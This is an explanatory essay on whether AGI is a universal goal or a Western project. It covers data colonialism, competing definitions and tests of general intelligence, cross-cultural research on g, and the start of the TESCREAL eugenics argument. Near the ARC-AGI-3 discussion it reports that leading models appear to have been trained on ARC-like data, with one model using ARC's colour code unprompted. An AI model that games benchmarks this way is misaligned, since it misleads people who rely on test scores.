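# Is AGI a universal scientific goal or a Western story? Postcolonial critiques of AI development

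## What postcolonial critics say about AI, and what is being disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but several companies are trying to build it and describe it as something that concerns all of humanity. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its chief executive restated the company's aims in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Euronews (2026) found the promise to all of humanity in both documents. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI expects AGI to give everyone new abilities, but also warns of misuse, drastic accidents and disruption to society. On this view, AGI is like nuclear fusion, a scientific goal that matters to everyone, whoever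 achieves it.

Critics see AGI as one culture's project presented as everyone's. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, who heads the competing company Anthropic. Both essays address "humanity", but Barkett argues that they come out of the American technology industry and carry its assumptions about which risks matter and which futures are worth building. Amodei projects that AI could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade, but the people who live there appear in his essay as beneficiaries and had no part in choosing the goal. The Global Center on AI Governance, which runs an observatory on AI in Africa, likewise objects to the idea of a "singular trajectory" toward AGI.

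The views of AGI as a universal goal and as a Western story are partly compatible. A project that starts in one industry in one country can still endanger everyone, or help people everywhere by curing malaria. Most of the dispute is about what AGI's origins imply.

### The critics' tools

Postcolonial critics study how colonial rule and its ideas still shape knowledge, culture and power. Decolonial critics, a related school mainly from Latin America, also seek to undo that influence and restore other ways of knowing.

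The best-known postcolonial argument comes from *Orientalism* (1978), in which Edward Said, a Palestinian-American literary scholar, argued that powerful societies describe weaker ones in ways that make ruling them look natural. He opens with a 1910 speech in which Arthur Balfour, a former British prime minister, defended the occupation of Egypt. Balfour argued that Britain knew what was good for Egyptians because it knew their civilisation and its long history of absolute government. He did not call on any Egyptians to confirm this, and he dismissed any who objected as agitators.

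The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called the patterns of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule "coloniality". His coloniality of power concerns who rules and who works. Spain had classified the people of its American colonies by race and taken tribute and forced labour from those it classed as Indians. Much of this classification survived independence. Peru's new republic brought back a head tax on Indigenous people in 1826 and collected it until 1854.

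Coloniality of knowledge concerns whose beliefs count as knowledge. Piotrowska's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* gives the example of Zimbabwe, where many communities understand spirits to act in daily life. European colonisers dismissed this as superstition, which also helped them discredit resistance. The spirit medium Mbuya Nehanda became the main symbol of that resistance. This half of Quijano's theory is the more contested. In a 2020 article, Paul Anthony Chambers accepted that the production of knowledge is political but argued that decolonial theorists had not adequately shown how Descartes's theory of knowledge is tied to today's inequalities in research.

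Dipesh Chakrabarty, an Indian historian, asked in *Provincializing Europe* (2000) why historians treat Europe's past as the general case and everyone else's as a late copy of it. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill, who held that self-government was the best form of rule but that Indians were not yet fit for it. Chakrabarty says this put Indians in a "waiting room" of history. To provincialise Europe is to treat its categories as the products of one place and check how well they apply elsewhere. Chakrabarty is criticising universalism, the claim that a standard, goal or finding holds for everyone whatever their culture, but he still calls European thought both indispensable and inadequate. The Global Center on AI Governance finds the same "not yet" in President Harry Truman's postwar talk of "underdevelopment". That talk placed the Global South (the poorer and mostly formerly colonised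 countries) at an early point on a single line toward Western industrial life, and the Center argues that AGI extends this line.

The terms centre and periphery come from economics. The centre makes the valuable goods and keeps most of the profit, while the periphery supplies labour and raw material. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) illustrates this with the Casa Lleó Morera, a house in Barcelona that a family built with profits from Puerto Rican sugar and whose façade tourists admire. Puerto Rico still suffers from food insecurity because its fertile land was long used to grow cash crops for Spanish merchants.

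### Data colonialism

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two communications scholars, extend this history to the digital economy. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they argued that companies which take data from human life are literally continuing colonial appropriation, with life itself in the place of land. They define data colonialism as "an emerging social order" for the appropriation of human life through data (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). In a talk on the book, they compared their thesis with Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism". They suspected that what others saw as a new phase of capitalism was a larger change, a new phase in the relations between capitalism and colonialism (Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

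In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian highlights a comparison that Couldry and Mejias make in two of their books. Spanish conquerors in the Americas sometimes read aloud the Requerimiento, which told Indigenous people to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Church or be dispossessed and enslaved. The listeners did not understand a word. Couldry and Mejias see the same structure when a user clicks "I agree". She formally consents to terms she cannot understand or negotiate, the company records what she does, and the record becomes property the company can exchange.

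In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (December 2026), Couldry and Mejias restated the thesis with AI at its centre. They now reduce colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the world for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. They argue that AI companies have treated almost everything that writers, artists and musicians create as fair game for training language models, and that the industry's infrastructure consumes a great deal of land and natural resources.

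By then the idea had spread well beyond universities. In an encyclical that May, Pope Leo XIV warned about the extraction of health data from vulnerable regions and about an age "colonial in another form", according to *"Magnifica humanitas" and the risk of the digital age* (Fides News Agency, 2026). The idea had also begun partly outside universities. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) shows that digital rights activists in the Global South had been developing and popularising the critique for a decade, which helps explain why scholars in several disciplines arrived at similar terms at about the same time.

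MIT Technology Review limited the colonial parallel from the start, noting that the AI industry does not capture land as the conquistadors did or run on mass slavery. The largest difference is the use of force. Perfil's *Colonialismo de datos* describes how the British South Africa Company strung telegraph wires across King Lobengula's territory in the late nineteenth century. His advisers suspected that white men meant to tie him up with the wires. Theწires were not used that way, but they helped the company coordinate troops when it went to war in 1893. By 1930 European settlers, 5% of the population, held about half the country. The case supports the critics, since a useful technology served conquest, but it also differs from a phone contract, which has no army behind it.

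Slobodian adds objections from the history of empire:

- People under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most users need a third party to point out that a company is harvesting their data.
- Empires worked through local middlemen, or compradors, and traded in goods that local people wanted. Phones also give their users real pleasure and save them time, and the literature on data colonialism tends to ignore this.
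- More than half of Americans hold a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions or funds. Many of the people who supply the data therefore share in the profits, an arrangement with few parallels in colonial history.

He concludes that "capitalism" already describes the situation, though he grants that "empire" may help to rouse people against injustices such as polluting data centres. *Between Knowledge and Value* (E-International Relations, 2023) criticises the concept of data colonialism from the opposite direction, arguing that it defines colonialism too narrowly. Colonies were also testing grounds for techniques of government, which an account based only on appropriation leaves out.

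Couldry and Mejias reply that they agree with Slobodian that capitalism remains the system that orders the world. They say they are tracing the colonial continuities that led to its present stage. Much of the remaining dispute is over the definition of colonialism. Theirs is very broad, because it requires neither foreign rule nor force, which are what most people mean by the word. A better test is whether data colonialism follows the 500-year-old map of historical colonialism, as Couldry and Mejias expect. Data collection fits that map poorly, because users in California accept the same sort of terms as users in Lagos. Labour and minerals fit it better. The Global Center on AI Governance points to Kenyan content moderators and to Congolese children who mine minerals for digital devices.

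### Four claims that need different evidence

The same article by the Global Center contains nearly every claim critics make about AGI: that it continues a Western idea of development, that its measure of minds is Western, that Africans do the worst-paid work behind it, and that it has drawn governments into speculative policy. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

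Historians would have to establish who came up with the idea of AGI, and why, from founding documents, correspondence and funding records. They would also have to check whether researchers in another tradition set out to build general machine intelligence without borrowing the idea. If any did, the claim that AGI came from a single culture would be weaker.

Critics question whose ideas of intelligence and value AI developers use. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that language models' answers often resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European populations, based on assessments in the style of Hofstede, who devised scales for comparing national cultures. The Global Center on AI Governance cites similar research on cognitive and psychological tasks, and contrasts the Western emphasis on abstract reasoning with the view in Zambia that intelligence includes social responsibility.

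Results of this kind show that models' responses are skewed, but not that every measure of ability is specific to one culture. A fault that a model finds in a computer program, for example, is a fault in any country. To support the stronger conclusion, researchers would need to let people from different cultures choose the tasks and then see whether the ranking of systems changes.

**Material burdens and gains.** This dispute is about who bears the burdens of AI development and who profits from it. Relevant evidence includes wage slips, water permits, electricity bills and share registers, as well as estimates of what would have happened otherwise. A low wage may still be better than the local alternative, which affects the size of the harm but doesn't settle whether the wage is fair.

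Critics disagree about whether the main problem is exploitation or exclusion. The Global Center holds that Africans are already part of the AI industry, but in work that is tedious, underpaid and often harmful. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, fear exclusion. They point out that colonialism depended on the labour of the colonised, while an economy run by AGI might not. They describe a loop in which AI systems come to allocate credit, insurance and contracts, and favour people whose identity and transactions they can verify. A street trader without records gets no loan, so she generates fewer records and her next application is weaker.

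Lechuga López and Lara also describe a best case, in which expert knowledge becomes cheap everywhere and location stops mattering, but they think it more plausible that present inequality will deepen. They take the possibility of AGI seriously, which shows that critics can object to its harms without dismissing it as a myth. Their argument remains a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by comparing how often lenders refuse informal workers before and after adopting AI, among applicants who are equally likely to repay.

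The political claim, that talk of AGI changes what governments do, is the hardest of the four to show. Barkett argues that the essays by Altman and Amodei make AGI look inevitable and their companies indispensable, which obscures slower or differently governed futures. But Barkett acknowledges that close reading, while it shows how a text works, can't establish whether anyone believes it. To show an effect on policy, a researcher would have to find officials relying on the idea of AGI and give some reason to think they would have decided differently without it. A government that wants data centres for jobs or for its army may build them whether or not its officials believe in AGI.

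### When an origin counts against an idea

Defenders of the universal picture can answer that judging a claim true or false only by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In 1897 Ronald Ross, an officer in the Indian Medical Service, found malaria parasites in the stomach of a mosquito that had fed on a patient. He worked for an empire that wanted healthy soldiers and officials. But mosquitoes do carry malaria, and Indians who wanted the British gone had as much reason as anyone to drain standing water.

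An origin does count against a belief, however, if the process that produced it would have led people to believe it whether or not it was true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and Guy Kahane set out its form in 2011. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. It follows that the belief is unjustified, at least until other support is found. Ross's belief passes this test because he could have found nothing in his dissections. Balfour's fails because he took Egyptians who welcomed British rule as confirmation of his view and dismissed those who opposed it as agitators, so nothing Egyptians said could have changed his mind.

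Debunking a claim removes a reason to believe it but does not prove it false. Suppose a company announces that AGI is near. The Global Center on AI Governance, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao, argues that companies can adjust the benchmark to suit themselves because intelligence has no scientific definition, and that they raise money on their progress toward it. If a company would make the announcement whatever its laboratories had found, the announcement is not evidence that AGI is near. AGI might still be near, and tests by people with no stake in the company would be more direct evidence. Showing only that the forecaster is American, rich or fond of science fiction does not weaken the forecast.

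"Humanity should build AGI" is a proposal, and people may reasonably ask who made a proposal in their name and who agreed to it. For this reason, Barkett argues that the visions of two executives, Altman and Amodei, cannot replace wider deliberation. Barkett does not claim that they are wrong about what AGI will mean, so the charge of genetic fallacy does not apply.

Critics have to pass the truth-sensitivity test too. Slobodian observes that if users do not feel dominated, the colonial analogy depends on the contested notion of internalised oppression. A theorist who treats protest as a sign of colonisation, and contentment as a sign of deeper colonisation, has Balfour's problem in reverse. Couldry and Mejias could avoid this problem by specifying in advance what pattern of consent, ownership or profit would persuade them to stop using the word "colonialism".

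## Can general intelligence be defined without a culture?

A company that promises AGI to humanity needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. Researchers have offered many definitions, and critics reply that each reflects somebody's opinion about which abilities count. How much this matters depends on how much the results would change if somebody else had written the definition. A formula that mentions no language, school or job has the strongest claim to be independent of culture.

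### A score over every possible environment

Two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published such a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They gathered definitions from psychologists and reduced them to one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". One of the psychologists was Robert Sternberg, who defined intelligence as skill in getting what you want from life within your own sociocultural context. Legg and Hutter saw no conflict with their own version, since they counted culture as part of an agent's environment. They then turned the sentence into mathematics:

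Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment can be a game, an exam or a job. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the final score, Υ.

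Legg and Hutter could not give infinitely many environments equal weight, so they gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor (the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data). Intelligence tests rely on the same rule. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on Υ, their measure of intelligence, because it can only play chess.

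Legg and Hutter claimed to have avoided defining intelligence by "any particular culture, species etc." They took computation to be a basic property of the world, not the product of one society, because every proposed model of computation has turned out to have the same power. But they admitted that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in their terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Changing that machine can reverse which of two agents ranks as more intelligent.

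Two simple games show how. In both, a player opens by moving left or right, then plays ten rounds worth a tenth of a point each. In Repeat, the player scores by making the same move as last time, and in Alternate, by making the opposite move. An agent that never changes its move, the Repeater, earns 1 point in Repeat and 0 in Alternate, while an agent that always changes its move, the Alternator, gets the reverse.

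Suppose reference machine A has a short instruction for "same as before", so that Repeat takes 3 bits to describe and Alternate takes 6. The weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the Repeater scores higher. Machine B has a short instruction for "opposite of before", which swaps the two program lengths, so the Alternator scores higher.

| Agent | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0.125 | 0.016 |
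| Alternator | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 0.128 | 0.139 |

These scores count only the two games. The full sum has infinitely many more terms, but the agents' order stays the same if they do equally well in all the other environments.

A theorem limits how much K depends on the choice of machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. A difference of 3 bits is negligible in a description of a million bits, but it changes an environment's weight eightfold, which matters most for the simplest environments because they carry the largest weights.

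The Learner in the table starts by alternating and switches permanently to repeating if its first round earns nothing. It loses at most a tenth of a point and scores highest on both machines. Legg and Hutter similarly expected that changing from one simple machine to another would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this hope has limits. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that, by construction, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter described an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, while any other first move leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. Changing the reference machine can give this environment nearly all the weight in the score. AIXI then scores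 almost 0, and an agent that makes a different first move scores almost 1. Learning doesn't help AIXI, because it gets no second attempt. With a similar change of reference machine, any program can score very close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter regarded the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody had found a rule for identifying natural ones. A rule could require the chosen machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that standard machine.

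None of this makes the formula Western. Mathematicians in Lagos and Zurich are equally free to choose a reference machine, and there is no sign that Europeans prefer machine A. If a culture's preferences enter the formula, they do so elsewhere, perhaps through Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent by its decisions across many environments but rejects simplicity as a reason for weighting those environments.

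The reward is a better candidate. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that definitions of this type treat intelligence purely as a means to given ends. An agent scores well by collecting whatever reward the environment gives, and never has to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing. In the Zambian view that the Global Center on AI Governance describes, an intelligent person is also socially responsible. Legg and Hutter could answer that their sum includes environments that reward responsibility. But those environments get very little weight, because each bit in the program that describes an environment halves its weight, and a program that described a village, with its debts, marriages and quarrels, would be enormously long.

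### Work that somebody pays for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which weights tasks by their market value. The purpose of this definition is clear to an employer or a tax authority, but "most" can be read in at least two ways, and the same system could count as AGI under one reading and not under the other.

In an economy of one software engineer in California who earns $150,000 a year and nine farmers in Malawi who earn $1,500 each, an AI system that could do the engineer's job but none of the farming would do 92% of the work by value and 10% by number of jobs. It would count as AGI if jobs were weighted by pay, but would fall far short if every job counted equally. Pay also reflects much besides skill. A nurse who moves from Manila to London earns several times as much for similar work, so weighting by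 pay would treat her work as several times more valuable in London.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter gives no weight to unpaid work. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work every day, and that women do about three quarters of it. An AI system could be useless for all of this work and still meet the definition.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly complain that the charter treats other kinds of work as less valuable, but they also call its definition perhaps the most explicit of all about its values. They compare it with the "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures what fraction of the jobs humans ordinarily do a machine could do acceptably. Because Nilsson's test counts jobs, the nine farmers would together carry more weight than the engineer.

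OpenAI and Microsoft may also have a private definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports from December 2024 about an agreement between the two companies, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Meeting that threshold depends on who can pay. A system that sold advertising might meet it alone, while one that diagnosed malaria perfectly for villagers with no money would bring OpenAI hardly any closer.

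The charter's definition uses prices as weights, so its results depend on the present distribution of income, which critics of colonialism regard as part of the problem. This makes it the most exposed of the four definitions to their objection. Nothing in it is false, though, and prices are the right weights for forecasting job losses.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Psychologists have measured human abilities for more than a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about general intelligence in machines has largely ignored their research, even though that research contains a definition. An exception is the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated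 adult and at least the same skill in each.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together across many people. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The team gave each ability ten points and adapted human tests for AI systems. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI. They published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

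| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Some of the sample questions come from one part of the world. The history questions concern the Congress of Vienna, the American civil rights movement, the end of the Cold War and the posture of Greek and Roman statues. Under "culture", the test-taker has to name the president of the United States. Correct English earns another three points.

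These questions have little effect on the total score. History and culture are worth two points each and English usage three, out of 100, and GPT-5 got 6 of those 7 points. If a panel in Accra replaced all of these questions with ones on the Ashanti Empire and Twi grammar, and GPT-5 failed every one, its total would fall from 57 to 51. Its worst result was a zero for storing new memories, an ability with no cultural content. Neither model could reliably recall what a user had told it the day before, and users in Accra would notice this as soon as users in Boston.

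Weighting the ten abilities equally is a bigger choice. A society that prized memory above all might give it half the points, and GPT-5 would then look much further from the goal. But GPT-5 would still rank above GPT-4 whatever positive weights a culture chose, because it did at least as well on all ten abilities. Reversing the ranking would require adding an ability at which GPT-4 was better.

The weights do affect how far away AGI appears to be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, separates the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from its use in measuring AI. Psychologists developed the theory long before anyone used it to judge AI, so they can't have designed it to favor AI systems. The test adaptations and the weights are later choices made for AI, and whoever made them should disclose them. The paper also leaves open whether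 an item that measures, say, working memory in a person measures the same thing in a machine, which no amount of validation on humans can settle.

### Puzzles without words

François Chollet, a French software engineer, wanted a test in which prior knowledge gives no advantage. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so playing chess well does not count as intelligence in a program trained on millions of chess games. In his test, ARC, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

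*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces the design to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1938 test in which people complete visual patterns, and to the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge. Core knowledge is the basic understanding of objects, shapes, numbers and purposes that underlies everything people learn later.

The third version of the test replaces the puzzles with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced it, describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five action keys and an undo key, and may also be able to click on a cell. She gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal herself. The designers use only objects, simple geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They ban numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys or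 flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". A player scores well by using few moves compared with human players, which penalises blind trial and error.

There is good evidence that people with very different lives share some of this core knowledge. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, including Spelke, tested the Munduruku, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, many of whom had little or no schooling. The researchers showed them six images at a time, five of which shared a geometrical property, and asked them to point to the odd one out. The Munduruku chose correctly about two thirds of the time, compared with the one sixth expected from guessing. They did about as well as American children, though American adults did better.

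The gap between the adults and the history of Raven's test are both reasons for caution. Psychologists long recommended such puzzles as fair to every culture because they contain no words. But in 1987 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 IQ points on a test of this type between 1952 and 1982. Genes don't change that fast, so something in Dutch life had made young men much better at a test that was supposed to be unaffected by culture. Schooling and more practice with abstract problems are popular explanations. ARC-AGI-3 may have a similar weakness. Its designers avoid resemblances to existing games, but people who grew up with screens already know that levels get harder and that keys make things move.

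For ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation recruited more than 400 untrained members of the public in San Diego and kept tasks that at least two of them could solve. So "humans can solve every task" means that at least two people in San Diego could solve each one. This shows that the tasks are possible for humans, but not that they are equally easy for people everywhere. The foundation could check that by testing people in many countries.

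AI systems have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. The best of them scored below 1% in March 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), each obtained with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

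The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Still, the 37-point gap between two harnesses on the same day is larger than any effect the cultural content of Hendrycks's questions could have. A study of whose choices shape the measurement of AGI should examine the engineers who set up the test at least as closely as the civilisation they come from.

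### Tests outside the West

Hendrycks and Chollet both rely on research about human abilities, most of it from Western countries. Its central finding dates to 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor g. If g appeared only among people who had been to Western-style schools, a definition of general intelligence based on it would not be universal.

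In a 2019 article, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for g, the general factor of intelligence, in existing test results from non-Western, non-industrialised countries. They found 97 samples from 31 countries, with 52,340 people in all, and ran a factor analysis on each sample. In 71 samples the analysis produced a single factor. The other 26 produced several factors, but in 23 of these the factors were correlated and yielded one general factor above them. On average, the first factor accounted for 46% of the variation in scores, about the same as in Western samples. Warne and Burningham concluded that g is probably universal among humans.

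This is strong evidence against the view that g is a Western invention. But the data came from existing tests. Psychologists had chosen the tasks, often from Western test batteries, and factor analysis can't reveal anything about skills that nobody measured. Finding the same pattern within each country also doesn't make scores comparable between countries.

In a 2001 article, Sternberg and colleagues described a test they wrote to measure whether children knew which herb to take for which complaint. They gave it to 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a rural Luo-speaking area of Kenya. Most of the children had parasitic infections, so this knowledge was useful in daily life, though the usual tests leave it out. The children also took conventional tests of reasoning, vocabulary and school achievement. Those who knew more about herbs did no better on the conventional tests, and did worse on some.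 The researchers suggested that families differ in what they expect from school. A child whose parents see her future in the village may learn from her grandmother and put less effort into English.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the herb test measures knowledge, which depends on how people spend their time. Children who spend more time learning about medicinal plants have less time for English vocabulary, so their scores on the two can diverge even if both draw on the same general ability to learn. One study of 85 children can't outweigh 97 samples on whether g exists. But it does show that a tester who relied on school-type tests would have missed real competence and ranked some of the most knowledgeable children near the bottom.

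Besides g's long association with eugenics, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a statistical objection to it. Factor analysis shows that a common cause could explain why test scores correlate, but many other arrangements of causes would produce the same correlations. The objection doesn't apply if g is only shorthand for those correlations.

A psychologist can estimate a person's general ability from an hour of puzzles because different mental abilities tend to go together in people, but they need not in machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person. This difference between humans and machines is much larger than the differences between cultures. Even if g were universal among humans, we could infer little from a machine's high score on a few tests about how it would do on the rest.

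### The case against a single goal

The most general critique is that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept. Calling a person intelligent both describes what she can do and expresses approval of it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide what is worth approving of. They list the decisions on which definitions differ, such as whether AGI needs a body. Some definitions require one, as in the test proposed by Steve Wozniak of Apple, where a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee, while others leave out physical tasks. Most definitions compare a machine with one person, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers the combined intellect of humanity.

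They object to technical experts, many of them in powerful companies, making such decisions on everyone's behalf and presenting them as technical. They don't regard the decisions themselves as mistakes. Nor do they think publishing the reasons is enough. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed nations supplied 89% of the government reviews of a summary for policymakers. The panel's choices may be open to inspection, but readers need specialist knowledge to see the alternatives. So they want the people AI will affect to help define its goals, through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies rather than referendums on every question.

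This argument establishes less than some postcolonial critics need, because a concept can contain values that aren't peculiar to one culture. "Healthy" is a thick concept, yet parents in every country want their children to be free of malaria. The positive proposal in *Unsocial Intelligence* itself relies heavily on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of democracy as a society's way of using its intelligence. Drawing on an American philosopher doesn't undermine the proposal, just as Chollet's nationality doesn't undermine ARC.

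In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of colleagues turn from the definition to the goal. They name six traps into which, they argue, talk of AGI leads researchers:

- The illusion of consensus. People use the same term and assume that they share a goal. OpenAI and Hendrycks mean quite different things by "AGI", and the usual Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI".
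- Supercharging bad science. If nobody has said precisely what AGI is, no experiment can refute a claim to be approaching it.
- Presuming value-neutrality. Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. The group's examples include Legg and Hutter's formula, and Warne and Burningham's preference for a purely statistical definition of intelligence on the ground that cultural definitions vary.
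- The goal lottery. A goal wins because of luck or money and not on its merits. The group gives the charter's stress on economic value as an example, and also the race for top scores on popular tests.
- Generality debt. Developers promise a system that will do everything, and so put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- Normalized exclusion. A technology that is supposed to serve everyone takes its goals from a few disciplines and companies, partly because very few others can afford the computing power.

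The group recommends that researchers state specific goals and pursue many goals by many routes, for instance by spreading computing power more evenly. It also recommends including more communities and disciplines in setting those goals. An "AI for medicine" project that followed this advice would name the disease, the patients and the measure of success, and would consult the patients about these choices.

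The paper considers keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better. It concedes that this option can't be ruled out, and it credits *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, with avoiding the first trap. Its strongest reason for still rejecting the option is that "intelligence" and "generality" both sound like benefits for everyone, so interested parties can attach their own utopias or disasters to "AGI" however carefully a researcher has defined it.

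The evidence for the six traps is uneven. The definitions by Legg and Hutter, OpenAI, Hendrycks and Chollet are good evidence of a false consensus. The worry about tests has also held up. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted that ARC would do more good than harm, since it would become another leaderboard to chase. *ARC-AGI-3* now reports signs that leading models had been trained on large amounts of ARC-like data, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The evidence of exclusion is weaker. Most of the examples, such as facial recognition that fails on Black people, come from narrow systems that nobody described as AGI, so giving up the goal of AGI would not by itself have prevented these failures.

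### A local scale for a global hazard

Even if every definition of AGI reflects its authors' interests, a definition can still measure something that matters to people who had no part in writing it. Legg and Hutter said that an agent with a high score on their formula would be a powerful and flexible piece of technology, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

Hurricanes are a useful comparison. Two Americans, the engineer Herbert Saffir and the meteorologist Robert Simpson, devised the scale that sorts them into five categories. Hurricane Maria was a category 5 storm when it reached Dominica in 2017, and it tore the roofs off most of the island's houses. The damage did not depend on the nationality of the scale's inventors. Dominicans could have designed a scale with different thresholds, and Maria would still have ranked at the top.

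But Saffir and Simpson's scale leaves out rain. Hurricane Mitch had weakened to category 1 by the time it came ashore in Honduras in October 1998. It then moved slowly inland, and its floods and landslides killed about 11,000 people, most of them in Honduras and Nicaragua. The category was correct for Mitch's wind speed, but people on steep, deforested hillsides needed a measure of rain instead.

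Tests of AI can fail in the same way. GPT-5 would still have earned full marks in mathematics if the Kenyan education ministry had set the paper, and any government has reason to care about a machine that can do this. But a health ministry that wants to know whether the same machine can safely advise a mother in Dholuo, the Luo language, about her child's fever needs a separate test, because none of the four scores measures that.

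## The argument from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in First Monday in April 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the wish to build AGI grew out of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a philosopher who spent years in one of the movements the paper criticises. If they are right, companies that promise AGI to everyone took the goal from a tradition that considered much of humanity unfit to reproduce.

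### The argument step by step

1. Seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL, form one "bundle". They have many members in common and, according to a summary of the paper by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they share both a hope of technological paradise and a fear of extinction.
2. The bundle descends from eugenics. The first wave of eugenicists followed Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. Genetic engineering later raised the prospect of improving people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres call the supporters of this idea a second wave. Transhumanism connects the two. Torres calls it the "backbone" of the bundle in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two authors.
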